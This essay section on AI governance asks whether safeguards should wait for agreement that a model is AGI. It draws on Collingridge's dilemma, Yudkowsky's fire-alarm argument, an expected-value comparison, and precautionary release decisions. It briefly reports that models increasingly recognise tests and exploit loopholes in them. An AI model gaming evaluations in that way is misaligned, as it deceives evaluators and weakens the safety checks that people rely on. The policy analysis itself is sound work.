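### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied how societies make decisions about technology, described a more general form of this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he thought people could easily control a technology in its early stages, but would not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they knew, control would be slow and expensive. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his summary of the first half of the problem: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

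A technology becomes harder to control partly because people and institutions adjust to it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups develop an interest in keeping the technology and obstruct later attempts to control it. This could easily happen with AI, since Bengio and colleagues put weekly users of leading systems at 700 million or more. A hospital that has reorganised its records office around a model will resist a rule that takes the model away, even if the evidence for the rule is good. Waiting for a verdict therefore allows harm in the meantime and makes the eventual safeguards harder to introduce.

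A verdict on AGI would not even supply the knowledge Collingridge thought was missing, because a system's level is a poor predictor of its effects on society. If everyone agreed that a model was Competent AGI, they would still have to find out whether it helped criminals, displaced workers or gave bad medical advice. A government that waited for the verdict would miss the period when control was easy, and still not know which harms to control.

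Collingridge proposed ways to deal with his dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma and neglect much of his other work, including these proposals. He recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies whose faults people can correct later, making performance less sensitive to error, and managing how far society comes to depend on one technology. A model that runs only on its developer's servers is easier to correct than one with published weights, because the developer can add a filter or withdraw the model. A firm that can switch between several suppliers is less likely to fight the withdrawal of one model. Developers and firms can take these precautions without knowing whether a model is AGI.

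### The missing fire alarm

Collingridge's dilemma is about knowledge and control, but people can also fail to act on knowledge they already have. Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that this would happen with AGI. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced the essay, a reply to people who wanted to postpone work on AI safety until AGI was closer.

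Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups of three students did not react to or report the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky argues that people don't want to look frightened, so they stay calm and check how others are reacting, while the others do the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

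Yudkowsky expected that there would be signs AGI was close, but that any of them would be open to argument, partly because even the people closest to a discovery can misjudge it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. These examples are weak evidence about technology in general, because Yudkowsky doesn't count the cases in which insiders were right or expected a breakthrough too soon.

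Yudkowsky's other reason doesn't depend on which historical examples he chose. When a machine does something impressive, either AI has advanced or the task was easier than people thought. The first impressive tasks machines complete will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. After Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, he argues, people mostly learned that a computer could play chess without techniques that generalise. A sceptic can offer the same explanation for any new result, and will sometimes be right.

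Yudkowsky predicted that there would be no unmistakable sign of AGI before "an actual running AGI", which leaves open the possibility that people would agree once one was running. The dispute over Astra makes this doubtful. If Astra is AGI, a running AGI did not produce agreement, and if it isn't, experts are still in the period of arguable signs that he described. Either way, a developer in September 2026 could not have used agreement as a trigger for precautions.

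He also proposes a way for people to check whether they are hesitating because of the evidence. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years should imagine that everyone else shares this estimate and thinks a certain policy is the right response. If the policy then feels reasonable, the person was worried about other people's opinions, not the estimate. This check works well for personal embarrassment but less well for policies that require cooperation. A company might hesitate to pause alone because its rivals would continue, and their opinions then affect what the pause would achieve.

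Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, strongly agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but not with his account of alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. Grace thinks groups usually escape danger because concern grows in stages. One person asks whether anyone else smells something, another thinks it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look.

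She finds the same pattern in larger risks. A few scientists worried about damage to the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences reported in 1976 that the evidence strongly supported them. National bans on the chemicals responsible seem to have followed. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, also began with a few people and grew until scientists held a conference on the risks at Asilomar, although some opposed the worriers until the end. No single event convinced everybody in either case.

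These examples are good evidence that societies can act before everyone agrees, but weaker evidence that they will act in time. Grace admits that the gradual process does not look obviously adequate for AI. A debate that takes several years might be fast enough to protect the ozone layer but too slow for a technology whose leading model changes every few weeks.

Grace also observes that fire alarms have to be built. The builder decides in advance how much smoke will set them off and what people should do when they ring. Making this rule before an emergency doesn't make the builder look frightened. A developer can similarly decide, before training a model, which test results will require it to add which safeguards. The rule can then take effect while people are still arguing about how to classify the model.

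### The cost of acting too early

Frequent false alarms are tolerable in a building because leaving usually takes only a few minutes. Yudkowsky could not recall ever leaving a building because of a fire alarm when there was an actual fire. Safeguards on an AI system can be far more disruptive, since they may block legitimate research, delay useful products or give a less careful competitor an advantage.

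Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early and waiting. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm, but if they act too early, they may introduce measures that are ineffective or harmful. Collingridge's warning about technologies also applies to these measures, which can become entrenched. For example, a company that has built its business around complying with a bad rule has a reason to defend it.

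A simple calculation can show when waiting is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that a system is dangerous, H the harm it would do without safeguards, e the share of that harm that safeguards would prevent, and C their cost. Adding safeguards immediately has an expected net benefit of

p × e × H − C

If people wait until they know whether the system is dangerous, they pay for safeguards only when they need them. But some of the harm may already have happened, so the late safeguards prevent a smaller share, e′. The expected net benefit of waiting is

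p × (e′ × H − C)

Suppose p is 10%, H is 1,000 and C is 10, and early safeguards would prevent half the harm. Acting immediately is worth 40. If late safeguards would prevent only a fifth of the harm, waiting is worth 19, so acting early is much better even though the system is probably safe. If the harm develops so slowly that late safeguards would still prevent half of it, waiting is worth 49 and is better. With these numbers, waiting is better only if late safeguards would prevent more than 41% of the harm.

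The calculation is only as reliable as its inputs, and nobody has reliable figures for catastrophic risks. A large enough H can also make it seem to justify almost anything, but if the safeguards don't work, e is zero and society bears C without any benefit. Evidence that a measure is effective may therefore matter as much as evidence that a system is dangerous.

Pre-release tests can also make an early trigger unreliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, and that tests often seem to overstate how useful a system will be. An early trigger can thus miss a dangerous model or flag a harmless one. Waiting may correct some of these mistakes, but only after they have affected people.

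### Safeguards without a verdict

Some developers have already taken precautions without waiting for agreement on a general capability level. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter level of its Responsible Scaling Policy than it had applied to its earlier models. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold that requires these protections, but it could no longer clearly rule that out. The safeguards were meant to stop people from using the model to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to make its weights harder to steal.

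OpenAI used similar reasoning in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. It restricted the model's strongest cyber capabilities at launch the next month, while experts were still arguing about whether Astra was AGI.

A general level would be a poor trigger for these safeguards even if everyone could agree on it immediately, because one ability may be enough to make a system dangerous. Morris and colleagues warn that the order in which a system acquires skills could matter for safety, giving the example of a system that becomes strong at chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. Such a system could be dangerous while its failure at most other work still kept it at the Emerging level.

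Morris and colleagues suggest that an AGI benchmark could include tasks that match the dangerous capabilities in Anthropic's safety levels. This would connect AGI levels to safety levels, but a developer would still need to look at the results for those tasks separately, because an overall score could hide a dangerous result among hundreds of harmless ones. They also warn that if such tests were published, malicious developers could train their models to do well on them.

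A "cannot rule out" rule requires a developer to add safeguards unless it can show that they are unnecessary. Suppose five of 100 models are dangerous, and tests can clear 70 of the 95 safe models but none of the dangerous ones. The developer would add safeguards to the remaining 30 models, including all five that need them and 25 that don't. If it instead waited for proof of danger, and its tests could prove only two of the five cases before release, it would avoid the 25 unnecessary sets of safeguards but release three dangerous models without protection.

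The better rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The precautionary rule works badly if the tests are poor. When testers can't clear any model, every model gets the same safeguards and the trigger no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones. A developer that designs and judges its own tests also has conflicting interests. It might choose a lenient test to avoid delaying a product, or exaggerate the danger to make the product seem impressive.

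The decisions on Claude Opus 4 and Astra are good evidence that companies can take precautions while a model's general level is in dispute. Those decisions don't show that either model was as dangerous as its developer feared, or that the safeguards were strong enough. Even a decision made before release can come too late, since the 2026 incidents happened during testing, before any broad use.

### Is a late verdict useless?

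Late verdicts can still help with precaution, because people can use them to improve the next trigger. If a developer restricts ten models and later learns that eight of them posed no additional danger, it can remove the safeguards from those eight and choose a better threshold for the next model. This partly answers the worry about entrenching bad measures, particularly if the original rule includes a review date. In discussing Collingridge's dilemma, Genus and Stirling make the related point that knowledge from similar decisions can help people avoid big mistakes with a new technology, even when they know little about the technology itself.

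When a restricted model causes no harm, it is hard to tell whether the restrictions worked or the model was safe all along. Researchers could compare it with an open model of similar ability, but only if somebody had already released one without the same restrictions. The lesson may also be out of date after 12 months, when the frontier has moved three doublings further. And some harms could be so severe that learning from them would do little to make up for the damage.

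Developers can learn sooner through staged release, in which they give a system to a small group before making it widely available. This lets people see how the system performs in real work without putting everyone at risk. In cybersecurity, staged release can also reduce the danger itself, because if the first users are responsible for protecting software, they can find and repair vulnerabilities before attackers have access to the same model.

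A small group is still unlikely to discover rare harms. Suppose the first users make 100,000 requests and nothing goes seriously wrong. By the 3/n rule, the developer can be 95% confident that serious harm occurs in fewer than about three requests per 100,000. If the public then makes a billion requests, there could still be up to about 30,000 cases of serious harm.

The selection of users is a bigger problem for detecting deliberate misuse. A developer chooses its first users because it trusts them, so they are the people least likely to plan an attack. They may discover that a model gives dangerous instructions if they test for it, but their ordinary use will reveal little about what criminals would try. Staged release is therefore better at finding accidents than at predicting abuse. Its advantage may also be brief, because if open models catch up within four months, a developer that takes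 a year over its stages will still be restricting its own model after people can get the same ability elsewhere.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil that no one should act on a declaration of AGI, and that it has no implications for which safety measures people need. They would therefore agree that a verdict on AGI is a bad trigger for precaution, but they object to the timing argument because they don't think an earlier verdict would be any better. They reject the idea of a critical point in AI development after which people can no longer stay in control.

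Their argument depends on a distinction between capability and power. Capability is what a system can do when given a task, while power is its ability to change its environment. Power depends on what people let the system do, such as spend money, direct experiments or act on the internet without approval. They argue that people can choose to keep AI as a tool under human oversight, however capable it becomes. They expect businesses to have strong reasons to do this and want regulation to reinforce those reasons where necessary.

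The distinction is useful because it identifies precautions that work at any capability level. A bank can limit how much money an agent may transfer without knowing whether the agent is AGI. But many people and institutions make such choices. Once a capable model is released openly, anyone who downloads it can decide how much power to give it, and the most careless users may matter more than the average business.

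Narayanan and Kapoor's point that diffusion takes decades gives good reason to doubt that a new model will transform the economy in a year. It is less reassuring about attacks, since a criminal group can use a model without waiting for hospitals, courts and factories to reorganise. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated attackers already use AI in their operations, although it's uncertain whether AI will help attackers more than defenders. Biological weapons may be harder for attackers because they require materials and laboratory work as well as information, but Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess how much these material barriers still hold people back. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there is time to respond if physical barriers slow attackers as much as they slow firms, but there may not be enough time if a model removes the main barrier.

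In their longer paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm that nobody prevented. Bengio and colleagues also think resilience is important, because other safeguards will probably fail sometimes. Their examples include strengthening critical infrastructure, developing tools to detect AI-generated content, and building institutions that can respond to unfamiliar threats. These measures are useful whether or not a particular model is AGI, and whether or not its developer publishes the weights.

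Even resilience requires acting early. A hospital cannot replace its old computer systems on the day of an attack, so it has to begin long before anyone knows which model an attacker will use. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will improve itself at an unlimited speed, but they admit they could be wrong and say that early warning systems for this are important. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this ability, since a system could be AGI while being far from able to improve itself in this way, or could have the ability while being far from AGI. On this point they are close to the developers who use specific thresholds, though they disagree with many of them about how dangerous AI is.

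A late verdict can come soon enough when harm develops slowly or can be reversed. In the early evidence, Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. A government that recognised this a year late could still pay for retraining or compensate people for lost income. These measures could still help, though imperfectly, since a year without work can damage a career.

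Other slow harms may be harder to reverse. Bengio and colleagues describe early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. If a school stops teaching a skill because students can use a model instead, it may struggle to restore the lessons later because its teachers have lost the skill too. A slow harm gives people time to respond only if they notice it while they can still change course.

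Even for job losses, which probably depend more on general ability than weapons risks do, governments don't need a verdict on AGI. They can measure employment, wages and vacancies, and commit in advance to fund retraining if these fall by a set amount. The money would come only after the harm had begun, but governments wouldn't have to wait for experts to agree on the cause or on whether it was AGI.
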